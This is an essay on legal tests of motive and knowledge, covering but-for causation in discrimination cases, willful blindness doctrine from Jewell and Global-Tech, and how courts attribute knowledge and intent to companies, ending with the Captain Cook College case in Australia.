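In *Eclairs Group Ltd v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (2015), all five UK Supreme Court judges ruled against JKX, but only Lord Hodge joined Lord Sumption in defining the directors' "primary" purpose by causation. Courts had previously looked for this purpose by ranking the directors' reasons. Sumption thought this was artificial, because a director whose reasons all support the same decision doesn't need to rank them when making it. A director may also be delighted by a side effect without acting to bring it about. Sumption would ask whether the board would have made the decision without the improper purpose. If not, the court should set the decision aside, even if the directors cared more about a proper purpose.

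That test might have given JKX a defense. The trial judge thought it "virtually inevitable" that the board would have suspended the votes even if it had considered only the missing information. But he refused to let JKX rely on this, because the company had not argued it and its opponents had not had a fair chance to question the directors about it. Sumption also held that any competing purpose must have been in the directors' minds at the time. Brennan had set a similar limit for employers, who cannot rely on a good reason that did not motivate them when they decided.

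The other three judges left the but-for test open because nobody had argued it at the hearing. Lord Mance doubted that it would be any easier to apply than a test of main purpose. Directors' messages before a vote are likely to reveal their main purpose, but directors seldom discuss what they would do without it. He also asked how sure a court would have to be that the board would have decided the same way. The court might have to find this probable or nearly certain.

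### Evidence of a decision nobody made

American judges have disagreed about whether a decision-maker's own testimony is enough to show that it would have made the same decision without the forbidden motive. In *Price Waterhouse*, Justice Byron White would have accepted such testimony from an employer if it was credible. Brennan expected objective evidence in most cases. He found it "baffling" to give special weight to the testimony of an employer that had denied a forbidden motive the court then found. His caution seems right, since few employers would testify against themselves.

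One kind of objective evidence is a comparator, a person in a similar position who lacks the trait in question. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019) shows how much comparators can prove and how lawyers attack them. Mississippi tried Curtis Flowers, who is Black, six times on charges of murdering four people at a furniture store, with the same lead prosecutor each time. Lawyers in a jury trial have a limited number of peremptory strikes, which let them reject jurors without giving a reason, but they may not strike jurors because of race. If the defense presents evidence of discrimination, the prosecutor must give a reason other than race, and the judge must decide whether it is the real one.

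| Jury selection in the Flowers trials | Black prospective jurors | White jurors |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes the prosecution used, of those it could have used, across the trials with racial records | 41 of 42 | not given |
| Strikes at the sixth trial | 5 of 6 | 1 of 20 |
| Questions at the sixth trial | 145 to the 5 it struck | 12 to the 11 who served |

The prosecution said it struck Carolyn Wright, a Black prospective juror, partly because she knew several defense witnesses. In a town of about 5,000 people, she had some connection to 34 people involved in the case. But the prosecution did not strike three white jurors who knew 31, 27 and 18 of them, and did not question those jurors individually about their connections. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for a seven-justice majority, inferred that Wright's connections were not the real concern.

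The lopsided questioning also made the comparison harder. A prosecutor who questions Black jurors closely will learn things he can later give as reasons for striking them. If he asks white jurors almost nothing, the record will contain no similar facts about them, and the two groups will look more different than they are.

Thomas, dissenting, argued that none of the white jurors was comparable to Wright. The furniture store had sued her over a debt, and the murdered owner's daughter, who had taken over the business, testified at the trial. Kavanaugh replied that Wright had paid the debt, which was 13 years old, though he accepted that the strike might have been permissible in a different context. Thomas has a point about the single comparison, because people who are alike in one way usually differ in several others, but individual differences are a poor explanation for 41 strikes out of 42.

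The justices asked whether race had motivated the strike "in substantial part", not whether the prosecutor would have struck Wright anyway. In *Snyder v. Louisiana* (2008), the Court had left open whether prosecutors have a same-decision defense.

A stated reason that changes or turns out to be false can also suggest a hidden one. The prosecutor in the sixth Flowers trial wrongly said Wright had worked with the defendant's sister, and made mistakes about three other Black jurors. Kavanaugh accepted that lawyers make errors in a hurried hearing, but thought a series of them was telling. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), a prosecutor first said his only concern about a Black juror was that the juror had a son close to the defendant's age, but later emphasized the juror's church instead. Such changes are weaker evidence when the speaker has had time to forget, or when a new lawyer is speaking for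 him.

Timing helps courts infer motive when a decision soon follows something that might have provoked it. The Mt. Healthy board dropped Doyle about a month after his radio call, though it also dropped nine other teachers. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), an employee complained that her employer had transferred her for suing it. But her supervisor had mentioned the possible transfer a day before the employer received the lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that going ahead with a plan already under consideration was no evidence of retaliation. A plan that predates the supposed motive is about the best evidence a court can get of what the employer would have done without it.

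Investigators can also create comparators. In a matched-pair test, two people who differ in one trait make the same request. Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, and Kent Willis, who was white, alleged that they each asked a Virginia landlord about apartments in 1978, and that the landlord told Willis it had vacancies but repeatedly told Coleman it had none. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that Coleman could sue even if she had never wanted an apartment, because federal law gave her a right to truthful information about housing. Willis could not sue on that basis, because the landlord had told him the truth.

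Researchers have used the same design on a larger scale. In a 2004 study described by Mossé and colleagues, economists sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Later experiments gave hiring models matched applications. Random assignment makes the 2004 result strong evidence about employers as a group, but weaker evidence about any one employer, because an employer with two equally good applicants and one vacancy has to reject somebody. A test run this year also can't establish why a manager dismissed a particular worker last year.

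### Changing race and nothing else

In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), quoted in Phenomenal World (2019), a federal appeals court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same." Matched-pair tests seem to answer that question. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the question rests on a mistake about race. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on white makeup to see how New Yorkers treat a white man.

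Kohler-Hausmann starts from the view, now common among scholars, that race is not a biological trait. Slavery, segregation and immigration law created racial categories and made skin color a sign of a person's place in society. Race is therefore tied to where people live, study and work, and it affects how others interpret those facts. Changing only a person's name or skin color changes a sign of race rather than race itself, because changing their race would also change what the rest of their résumé means. She accepts that tests with matched résumés can provide evidence of discrimination. In her view they do so because we already believe that applicants with those credentials deserve the same treatment, not because the experiment has isolated the effect of race.

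*Bostock* illustrates a related difficulty that Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann call an inherent ambiguity in the but-for test (*Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court*). Gorsuch compared a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to men. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the right comparison was between a gay man and a gay woman. An employer who fires all gay workers would treat Gorsuch's pair differently and Alito's pair alike. Both justices changed the worker's sex but disagreed about what to hold fixed, and the rule of changing one thing at a time can't settle that disagreement.

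One reply to Kohler-Hausmann is that only the *perception* of race needs to change, since employers respond to what they believe about an applicant. This answer is practical for résumé studies, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question whether the effect of perceived race is the same as racial discrimination.

Mossé and colleagues have a better reply, because they treat race as a cause while accepting that society constructs it. They imagine a bird that pecks at anything red. Nobody can turn a red object blue without changing its exact shade, for example from crimson to cyan. Yet redness causes the pecking, because every shade of red has the same effect on the bird. On their account, race is a broad category like red, and appearance, ancestry and social circumstances are like the shades. Changing a person's race means changing some of these details, and race causes a decision if such a change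 alters the decision. A study that changes only the name on a résumé measures the effect of race if other ways of changing race would have had about the same effect. That may not be true if, for instance, employers also take the name as a sign of social class.

This answers the claim that race cannot be a cause, but we still have to decide which details belong to race. Suppose an employer rejects every graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, whatever their name or skin color. A test that changes the applicant's name but not the university will find no discrimination. If a Howard degree is part of what makes up race, the test should have varied the degree too. Mossé and colleagues accept that deciding what counts as part of race is partly a moral choice, so a court has to make that choice before it can interpret the result.

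## Willful blindness

The partners at Price Waterhouse knew that Ann Hopkins was a woman, so the dispute was about whether her sex had influenced them. In willful blindness cases, the defendant says that he did not know the crucial fact, but there is evidence that he avoided finding out. American courts usually hold that such ignorance doesn't excuse him. (Scholars also write of willful or contrived ignorance, and lawyers call the standard direction to jurors the ostrich instruction.)

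### The void in the trunk

Charles Jewell and a friend drove from Los Angeles to Tijuana, where a stranger in a bar offered to sell them marijuana. They declined, so he offered them $100 to drive a car back to Los Angeles. The friend refused because, he later testified, "It didn't sound right to me." Jewell accepted. He looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, where he noticed "a void" but did not investigate it. It was a secret compartment, and customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana inside.

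Prosecutors charged Jewell with "knowingly" importing and possessing the drug. The trial judge told jurors that they could convict him even if he was not actually aware of it, as long as his ignorance resulted "solely and entirely" from a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. The jury convicted him, and nine of the 13 Ninth Circuit judges upheld the conviction in *United States v. Jewell* (1976). Judge James Browning reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are less than certain about. He also worried that if only certainty counted, couriers would avoid learning what they were carrying and could then truthfully deny knowledge.

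Browning relied on the Model Penal Code, under which a person knows a fact if he is "aware of a high probability of its existence" and does not actually believe the opposite. Anthony Kennedy, then a Ninth Circuit judge, relied on the same rule in his dissent, because the jury instruction had mentioned neither the high probability nor the exception for sincere belief. He imagined a child whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico. Even if the child deliberately takes it home without learning what is inside, he is innocent unless he realizes that it probably contains drugs. Kennedy also thought that the Code's rule defines knowledge rather than substituting for it, whereas the trial judge had let jurors convict a man they believed was ignorant.

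### The copied fryer

The leading Supreme Court decision is a civil case about deep fryers. The French company SEB held an American patent on a fryer whose outside stays cool. In 1997 Sunbeam, an American competitor, asked a Hong Kong manufacturer called Pentalpha to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's design. The lawyer didn't find SEB's patent and wrote a letter saying that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found.

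In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), the Supreme Court considered whether Pentalpha, a Global-Tech subsidiary, had induced Sunbeam to infringe SEB's patent. Pentalpha was liable only if it knew that Sunbeam's sales were infringing, and there was no direct evidence that it knew of the patent before April 1998, when Sunbeam told it that SEB had sued. Eight justices held that willful blindness could satisfy the knowledge requirement. Justice Samuel Alito's opinion required that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

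Pentalpha had researched the market and chosen to copy a fryer that was selling well, so jurors could conclude that it thought the design was advanced and probably patented. It had also copied a model made for sale overseas, and its president, John Sham, who was named as an inventor on many American patents, knew that such products usually carry no American patent markings. Alito found Sham's decision not to tell the lawyer about SEB's design even more revealing, because he could see no motive for it except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability". When asked at trial whether the lawyer would have done better if he had known about the design, Sham answered only that a patent search is not an "easy job".

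The lower court had set a lower bar, treating "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk" of a patent as a form of knowledge. Alito rejected this because a known risk may be well below a high probability, and indifference requires no effort to avoid finding out. Suppose a manufacturer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that someone has patented a part, and starts selling it without checking. He may be reckless, but he is not willfully blind. If he never thinks about patents but should, he is negligent. He is willfully blind if he is nearly sure that a patent exists and arranges the search so that it will miss it.

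Kennedy, by then a Supreme Court justice, was the only dissenter. He thought jurors might have inferred actual knowledge from the same facts, because someone who avoids confirming a belief often has good reason to think it true. That would have been a simpler way to reach the same verdict. He also complained that the majority seemed to approve willful blindness for every federal crime that requires knowledge, without hearing from criminal defense lawyers. Lower courts were already applying the doctrine widely. Simons (2022) lists cases on stolen property, money laundering, foreign bribery, environmental crime and unpaid child support, and expects *Global-Tech* to encourage further use.

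### Failing to ask

Nicholas Janis, a gambler, owned a small house near Chicago. In 1982 he rented it to a bookmaker he knew, who said it was for a recently divorced friend. The bookmaker's organization used the house to take bets by phone. At Janis's trial, the judge gave the jury the ostrich instruction, and the jury convicted him of helping to run an illegal gambling business.

In the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Giovanetti* (1990), Judge Richard Posner held that the trial court should not have given a willful blindness instruction about Janis, a landlord whose house was used for gambling. The government argued that Janis could easily have driven past the house because it was just off his road to work. Posner replied that Janis had merely "failed to display curiosity". It would have been different if the house had stood on his usual road and he had changed his route to avoid seeing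 it. There was plenty of evidence that Janis had known about the gambling from the start, but none that he had avoided finding out. The instruction could therefore only confuse jurors, who might have convicted him for negligence because a sensible landlord would have checked.

Posner accepted that avoidance can be purely mental, as when someone cuts off his normal curiosity "by an effort of will". This exception is hard to apply because a person who suppresses a question and a person who never thinks of it may behave identically. The same court seems to have been less strict about what counts as avoidance in the case of two gun sellers, Inglese and Baumhardt. According to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2002), they asked no follow-up questions despite signs that customers were buying guns for other people. Inglese testified that he would not ask any if a customer had a state firearms card and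 claimed to be buying for himself. The judges approved the ostrich instruction because the sellers had not acted on these signs. One way to reconcile the decisions is that the sellers were already dealing with the buyers and only had to ask, whereas Janis would have had to go and look.

### If they had known

*Global-Tech*'s requirements concern the defendant's actual beliefs and actions. A court may have to consider whether he would have learned the truth if he had not avoided it, but that hypothetical helps explain why he did not know the truth rather than why he committed the crime. Courts do not ask whether Jewell would still have driven the car if he had opened the compartment and seen the marijuana.

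Some scholars, including the legal philosopher David Luban, think this further question decides how much he is to blame. *Contrived Ignorance* (Luban 1999) describes criminal defense lawyers who rarely ask their clients, "Did you do it?" They ask what evidence the police have, and cut off a client who starts to say too much, so that they can later deny knowing. On Luban's approach, a person who avoids the truth is as culpable as one who knows it if he would have acted the same way had he known. His ignorance then gave him an excuse but did not affect what he did. If the truth would have stopped him, he is less culpable.

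People outside the law also reason this way. *A Framework for Blaming Willful Ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) reviews experiments on how people assign blame. In one, participants read about a chief executive who launched a product without knowing it was harmful. If he had chosen to remain ignorant, they thought he was more likely to have launched it even if he had known about the harm than if his ignorance was unintentional. This inference is reasonable because information is useful for a decision only if it might change the outcome, so a person who turns it down may already have decided. When the experimenters specified what the ignorant person would have done with the knowledge, it mattered less to participants whether the ignorance was deliberate.

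But people also avoid information because it *would* change their decision. Posner imagined the landlord, Janis, taking a detour to avoid seeing the betting operation. In this hypothetical, Janis wants the gambling to succeed, but proof of it might force him to withdraw because he could no longer plead ignorance if prosecuted. Avoidance alone therefore doesn't show what a person would have done had they known.

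Posner's landlord also creates a problem for Luban's approach. He would have stopped if he had known, but only because he feared conviction, and it would be odd to blame him less for that. The hypothetical works better if the actor learns the truth but faces no greater risk of punishment. Jewell looks blameworthy on that version. He told a drug agent he had thought there was probably something illegal in the car, but since he had found nothing, he assumed the officers at the border wouldn't either. This suggests he was more worried about getting caught than about what he was carrying.

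### Blame and knowledge

Browning's claim that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge is called the equal culpability thesis. In *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, the philosophers Douglas Husak and Craig Callender doubted that it could justify convictions like Jewell's. They begin by asking whether willfully ignorant people already know the truth. They imagine two people, Smith and Jones, who have the same evidence that a gem is a diamond. Smith has no way to test it. Jones has a ruby and knows that only a diamond will scratch it, but he doesn't do the test because he would rather not find out. If Smith doesn't know that the gem is a diamond, neither does Jones, because refusing to test the gem doesn't add to his evidence.

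Some defendants have enough evidence to know the truth without looking. To convict the others of a crime that requires knowledge, a court must treat a different mental state as knowledge. Husak and Callender object that this violates the principle of legality, which forbids punishing people for conduct that merely resembles a crime, so they consider it irrelevant whether the two mental states are equally blameworthy. Kennedy made a similar objection in both his dissents.

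Husak and Callender also reject the Code's requirement of a high probability. Suppose a stranger offers a tourist $100 to carry a suitcase and refuses to say what is in it. A tourist who agrees without looking inside is a standard case of willful ignorance. Now suppose the stranger gives suitcases to three tourists and truthfully tells them that two are empty. Each can think his own is probably harmless, but Husak and Callender believe that anyone who would convict the first tourist would also convict whichever of the three is carrying the drugs. They would instead require a well-founded suspicion, a quick and ordinary way to check, and a desire to keep a defense in case of arrest. Their example shows that a person can avoid learning the truth even when drugs are unlikely, but a tourist who thinks there is a one-in-three chance of drugs seems reckless rather than close to knowing.

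Several federal appeals courts have also required proof that the defendant wanted to preserve a defense. The Ninth Circuit rejected this requirement in 2007, and most other federal appeals courts do not impose it, according to the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch.

Sarch (2019), in *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant*, agrees that willful ignorance is not knowledge, but thinks it can sometimes justify the same conviction. He also finds the Code's rule too broad in one respect, because it does not require the person to have avoided learning the truth. Under that rule, a courier who thinks there is a 60% chance of drugs in a suitcase, and has no feasible way to check, might count as knowing, though Sarch would call him reckless.

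To test the equal culpability thesis, Sarch compares two people who commit the same act and differ only in that one knows the crucial fact and the other is willfully ignorant of it. He rejects the easier test of comparing the willfully ignorant person with the least blameworthy person who could be guilty of the crime. A secretary whose boss bullies her into helping with a fraud may know about it and still deserve little blame. A slightly careless accountant might be as culpable as she is, so if she were the standard, a court could convict him of knowingly assisting a fraud he knew nothing about.

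Sarch concludes that the thesis is true of some willfully ignorant people but not all. Everyone who acts despite a serious suspicion of this kind is at least reckless, but recklessness is less culpable than knowledge. The *Review of Criminally Ignorant* explains that Sarch makes up the difference with a culpable breach of a "duty to reasonably inform oneself". The duty is conditional, so someone who suspects that a delivery is illegal can turn it down instead of investigating, as Jewell's friend did. Someone with a justification or excuse for remaining ignorant is less culpable. Ferzan, in *Sarch, Alexander. Criminally Ignorant*, describes this as combining two kinds of culpability to equal knowledge. This plausibly explains why avoidance makes recklessness worse, but it is hard to say when the two together are as culpable as knowledge.

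Sarch would answer the objection from legality by having legislatures write the rule into statute where the courts' own justifications fall short. He also argues that ignorance, however culpable, should not by itself count as purpose. A courier who avoids looking in a suitcase may be treated as knowing that it contains drugs, but that does not show that he was trying to bring drugs into the country.

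### Three people who decline to look

Suppose two drivers accept Ray's offer. Both think the compartment almost certainly contains drugs, and both deliberately leave it shut. If Ray had shown them the marijuana, the willing driver would still have taken the job, while the reluctant driver would have turned it down.

Courts treat the two drivers alike. Each believed there was a high probability that he was carrying drugs and avoided confirming it, so a jury can convict either one of knowingly importing them. This seems right for the willing driver, whose ignorance served only to protect him. But his willingness can't replace the other requirements. Many people might carry drugs for enough money, but one who carries them without suspecting it has not committed the crime.

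The reluctant driver is harder to judge. Sarch's comparison doesn't quite work for him, because a driver who knew about the drugs and drove on would differ from him both in what he knew and in what he was willing to do. On Luban's approach the reluctant driver is therefore less to blame, which seems correct. But he still took the money and avoided learning the one fact that would have made him refuse it, and every courier has a reason to claim afterwards that he would have refused. Sarch suggests that motives should not affect guilt but perhaps should affect the sentence. The same compromise would suit the reluctant driver, provided he has better evidence than his own word, such as having turned down a similar job when he learned what it involved.

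The third person is a defense lawyer whose client wants to testify that he was not the shooter. The lawyer strongly suspects this is a lie, and changes the subject whenever the client seems about to confess. Taken literally, *Global-Tech*'s requirements would cover the lawyer, and he could be treated as knowingly presenting false testimony. Kennedy used a similar example to question whether such a lawyer is as culpable as one who knows. Husak and Callender's requirement of a motive doesn't obviously exclude the lawyer, because he also wants to be able to deny knowing.

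Hellman (2009), in *Willfully Blind for Good Reason*, proposes that avoiding the truth is culpable only if doing so is unjustified. She argues that some lawyers and doctors are justified in not finding out whether a client or patient is truthful. A court should take that justification into account, since a client who expects his own lawyer to interrogate him may hide facts that would help his defense. But the justification has limits. Luban (2009), in *Contrived ignorance*, recounts how two businessmen used an unsuspecting law firm to close hundreds of millions of dollars in fraudulent loans backed by forged leases. If lawyers in that position began to suspect the leases, the need to defend people accused of past crimes would not justify helping with the next loan.

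### Evidence of avoidance

Prosecutors first have to show that the defendant suspected the truth. The reaction of someone else who had the same information can help show this, much like a comparator in a discrimination case. Jewell's friend heard Ray's offer and thought it sounded wrong. A gambler who knew Janis had suspected that the rented house was being used to take bets, and Posner allowed jurors to consider whether Janis had drawn the same conclusion from the same facts. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the other person may have been more alert.

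The next step is to show that the defendant did something to remain ignorant. Sarch imagines the chief executive of a car company who suspects that managers are faking emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate, but he says the money should go to the new headquarters. He also orders them never to mention the matter to him again and not to discuss it with engineers who might know about it. Refusing the investigation is weak evidence by itself, because investigations are expensive and companies have other uses for the money. The order to keep quiet is much stronger evidence, because it saves no money and so the budget can't explain it. Alito reasoned the same way about Sham, who could have told his lawyer about the SEB fryer without spending anything.

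Skipping a check is more suspicious when the check is quick, reliable and routine. Kirfel and colleagues report that people blame a willfully ignorant person less when the information was hard to get. An incomplete search can also be evidence of avoidance. Jewell looked in several places but did not investigate the void, and Pentalpha paid for a patent search but withheld the fact most likely to make the search succeed.

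A break from the defendant's usual practice is often the best evidence, because his earlier behavior suggests what he would have done if he had not been avoiding something. Posner's landlord normally takes the main road and changes his route only when it would take him past something he doesn't want to see. In another case Posner cited, a drug trafficker sometimes pretended to be busy under the hood of his car while the drugs changed hands. A company, including an AI developer, that normally tests its products but skips the test on a suspect one invites the same inference. But someone like Inglese, who never asks questions, has no usual practice to break, so a court has to compare his conduct with what others in his trade would ordinarily do, which is closer to a test of negligence.

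## How companies are found to know and intend

In *Global-Tech*, Justice Alito inferred Pentalpha's beliefs largely from what its president, John Sham, had done and said. This is harder in a large company, where one employee may write a policy, another apply it and a third receive the complaints, and perhaps none of them has the state of mind the law requires. Courts and legislatures have therefore had to decide whose state of mind counts as the company's, and whether its policies and practices can count instead.

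### Employees and senior managers

American federal courts generally hold a company guilty of a crime if an employee commits it in the course of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The U.S. Supreme Court approved this rule, known as respondeat superior, for crimes in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), after a railroad's assistant traffic manager had arranged illegal rebates for sugar shippers. The justices reasoned that a company acts only through its agents, so some offenses would go unpunished if the agents' knowledge and purposes did not count as the company's.

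Prosecutors use the same evidence they would use against an individual, such as emails and testimony about what one employee knew or wanted. That employee can be junior and may even have been disobeying instructions, so a conviction reveals little about the company as a whole.

English criminal law long treated a person's knowledge or intent as the company's only if that person was senior enough to represent its "directing mind and will". In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a store advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged a customer the full price because the manager had not checked the shelves. The House of Lords held that a store manager was not part of Tesco's directing mind, so his failure was not Tesco's. This rule works for a small firm whose owner makes every decision, but it made large companies hard to convict because the people at the top seldom handle the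 details.

Parliament has since relaxed the rule in two steps, described in HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences*. From December 26, 2023, a company was guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud, if a senior manager committed it. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this to all offenses from June 29, 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the manager must have acted within their actual or apparent authority. Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that "senior manager" covers anyone with a significant role in managing the organization's activities or deciding how to manage them.

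The Act lets more people's thoughts count as the company's, but prosecutors must still prove that one senior manager committed the offense, including its mental element. It does not help them if the guilty knowledge is scattered among several people. Under another English offense, in force since September 2025, a large organization can be guilty of failing to prevent a fraud that its employees or agents commit for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures against fraud. Prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone senior knew about the fraud.

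### Adding up what employees know

James McDonough was a regular customer at a Boston branch of the Bank of New England. Federal rules required banks to report any cash transaction over $10,000 within 15 days. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, McDonough handed a teller two to four checks, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in a single bundle of cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

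A jury convicted the bank, which appealed. In the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), Judge Hugh Bownes held that using several checks did not turn one withdrawal into several. The harder question was whether the bank had "willfully" failed to report, meaning that it knew about its duty to report and specifically intended to break the law.

The two head tellers knew how McDonough withdrew his cash. An auditor had discussed with them the need to combine a customer's transactions, and a project coordinator had sent a memo about this to every branch manager and head teller. Employees found the withdrawals odd, guessed that McDonough was a bookmaker and suspected that he was splitting his checks to avoid a report. One former teller testified that Patricia Murphy, a head teller, knew the withdrawals had to be reported but once chose not to file a report because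 McDonough was "a good customer".

The trial judge gave jurors two ways to find that the bank knew such withdrawals had to be reported. The bank knew if any employee, acting within the scope of the job, knew. It also knew the sum of what all its employees knew, so if one knew part of the reporting requirement and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. Lawyers call this collective knowledge. The bank objected that this instruction could make a company guilty merely because its departments communicated badly. Bownes replied that large companies divide knowledge into compartments, which made the instruction "not only proper but necessary".

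To conclude that the bank acted willfully, jurors also had to find either that an employee had willfully failed to report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. The judge told them to consider how the bank had informed its employees of the law, checked on their compliance and responded to warnings.

One such warning came on August 7, 1984, when the branch manager and head teller learned that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable. The bank still had about a week to report the latest one on time, but failed to do so. Bownes allowed jurors to use the bank's later conduct as evidence of its earlier attitude. That seems reasonable, because the bank's response to the warning suggests what it would have done if warned sooner. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a bank under investigation may worry that a late report will look like a confession.

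The jury acquitted McDonough and both head tellers. The verdict does not show whether jurors relied on one employee's willful failure or on the indifference of the bank as a whole, though Murphy's acquittal suggests they relied on the bank's indifference.

### Why purposes do not add up

Suppose a chemist at a supply company knows that a solvent dissolves a certain kind of tank lining, and a salesman there knows that a customer's tank has that lining. A driver delivers the solvent, and it ruins the tank. Under the collective knowledge approach, the company knew the solvent would ruin the tank. But nobody delivered the solvent in order to ruin the tank, and the sale would have gone better if the tank had survived.

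Pieces of information can be added together because each is still true when someone else learns it, but a purpose has to guide what somebody does. The driver was following his delivery schedule, and what the chemist knew did not influence him. Even if an accountant at the company hates the customer and would be glad to see the tank ruined, that is not why the driver made the delivery.

The total also does not show what the company would have done if someone had put the facts together. It might have canceled the order. Indifference therefore mattered in the Bank of New England case as evidence of how the bank treated the information it had. But indifference is closer to recklessness than to purpose, and it would not prove that a bank had aimed to hide a customer's cash. It was enough in that case because Bownes relied on Supreme Court decisions that let indifference to a regulatory statute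 count as willfulness.

Some courts won't even combine the knowledge of different employees. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil case about false claims for government money, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., threw out a verdict because jurors might have found that the company had guilty knowledge by combining what several employees innocently knew.

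### Culture and systems

Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, prosecutors who charge a company with an offense that requires intention, knowledge or recklessness must prove that the company authorized or permitted the offense. They can do this by showing that the board or a senior manager authorized or permitted it, that the company had a culture that encouraged or tolerated it, or that the company lacked a culture that required compliance. The Code defines corporate culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the company or the relevant part of it. A written ban on bribery may therefore do little to protect a company whose salespeople know that they can ignore it.

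One factor under the Code is whether the employee who broke the law reasonably expected that a senior manager *would have* authorized it. Prosecutors could support the claim that the employee expected this with evidence that managers had approved similar offenses before. The Code is less convincing where it counts the mere lack of a good culture as proof of intention, because a company can neglect its culture without wanting anyone to break the law.

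In *'Systems Intentionality'* (2024), the Australian law professor Elise Bant proposes a more general theory, that companies reveal their states of mind in their systems of conduct, policies and practices. Under this theory, a court can examine how a company works without first finding a guilty executive. In an article for ANZSOG, a school of government, she argues that the older rules fit modern companies badly because knowledge is spread across departments, often well below the board, and an automated process may cause harm with little or no human involvement. An AI company's systems might cause harm in the same way.

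England's Law Commission considered both approaches in its review of corporate crime but left them out of the options it gave the government, according to *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality* (2023).

### The college that removed its safeguards

The most important test of Bant's theory so far is the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, which sold online diplomas. Under a federal loan program, the government paid the tuition and the student owed the government that amount plus 20%. The debt arose if the student was still enrolled at a deadline two weeks into a unit, even if they had never logged in.

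The college recruited most of its students through agents, who earned a 20% commission when a student passed the deadline. Some agents misled people about the debt, offered them free laptops or answered the entry quiz for them. The college had two main safeguards. About two days after someone applied, an employee phoned them without the agent present to check that they understood the cost and could do the course. The college also withdrew students before the deadline if they did not log in and it could not reach them.

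Enrollments began to fall in April 2015. Agents complained that the process was too complicated and sent students to other colleges. On September 7, the college replaced its phone call with one the agent made while sitting with the applicant, and stopped withdrawing students it could not reach.

| Online courses at Captain Cook College | November 1, 2014 to September 6, 2015 | September 7 to December 18, 2015 |
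|---|---|---|
| Enrollments | 1,316 | 7,324 |
| Enrollments that passed the first deadline | 806 (61%) | 6,032 (82%) |
| Of those, share that never logged in | 27.9% | 86.5% |
| Of those, share that completed no unit | 81.9% | 98.9% |
| Tuition claimed from the government | A$7.4 million | A$54.2 million |
| Tuition claimed for students who never logged in | A$2.0 million | A$46.1 million |

These figures imply that about 580 enrollments in the first period and 810 in the second passed the deadline and involved at least one login. Because the second period was a third as long, the number of these enrollments per month rose about fourfold. But enrollments that passed the deadline without any login rose from roughly 225 to 5,200, which is about 70 times as many per month.

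The college stopped enrolling students in December because the government had capped its loans. It kept claiming money until September 2016 for students it had already enrolled.

### What the judges held

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued the college for "unconscionable" conduct, which Australian consumer law prohibits. This was a civil case, so the Criminal Code's rules on corporate culture did not apply. The college argued that it had not intended its agents to mislead anyone and that, without such an intention, removing protection against a risk is not unconscionable. All seven High Court judges ruled against it, but they disagreed about whether intention mattered.

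Chief Justice Stephen Gageler and Justice Jayne Jagot held that the regulator did not have to prove that the college intended the misconduct. A foreseeable increase in the risk could be enough, and the college had known that misconduct and unsuitable enrollments were already common. They accepted a "real" line between intending agents to mislead people and intending to profit from enrollments when some agents were misleading people. Two other judges agreed on this point, so a majority did not need Bant's theory to decide the appeal.

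Justice Michelle Gordon did use it, writing that systems are "inherently purposive" and that a court can infer what a company intends from how it designs them. Some systems also imply knowledge, because a company whose business model is profitable only when it exploits vulnerable customers is counting on such customers to exist. Gordon inferred that the college had meant to remove controls on unsuitable enrollments in order to raise revenue.

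Justice James Edelman also cited Bant, but defined intention more carefully. He held that a company intends what its system adopts as an end or as a means to an end, and that foresight, even of an inevitable result, is only evidence of intention. The college's end was profit, and in his view its means were enrolling more unsuitable students and gaining more enrollments through misconduct, whether or not any individual had chosen those means.

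The test of failure suggests that Edelman was right about one safeguard but perhaps not the other. If every agent had become honest on September 7, the simpler phone call could still have brought in more students, because willing applicants would also have found it easier to enroll. The plan therefore did not need agents to lie. But the college had been withdrawing only students who were not logging in and did not answer its calls. Ending those withdrawals could directly increase revenue only if such people stayed enrolled past the deadline, and the trial judge thought that most of them probably didn't know they were enrolled. Their debts therefore look much more like a means of raising revenue than a side effect of the plan.

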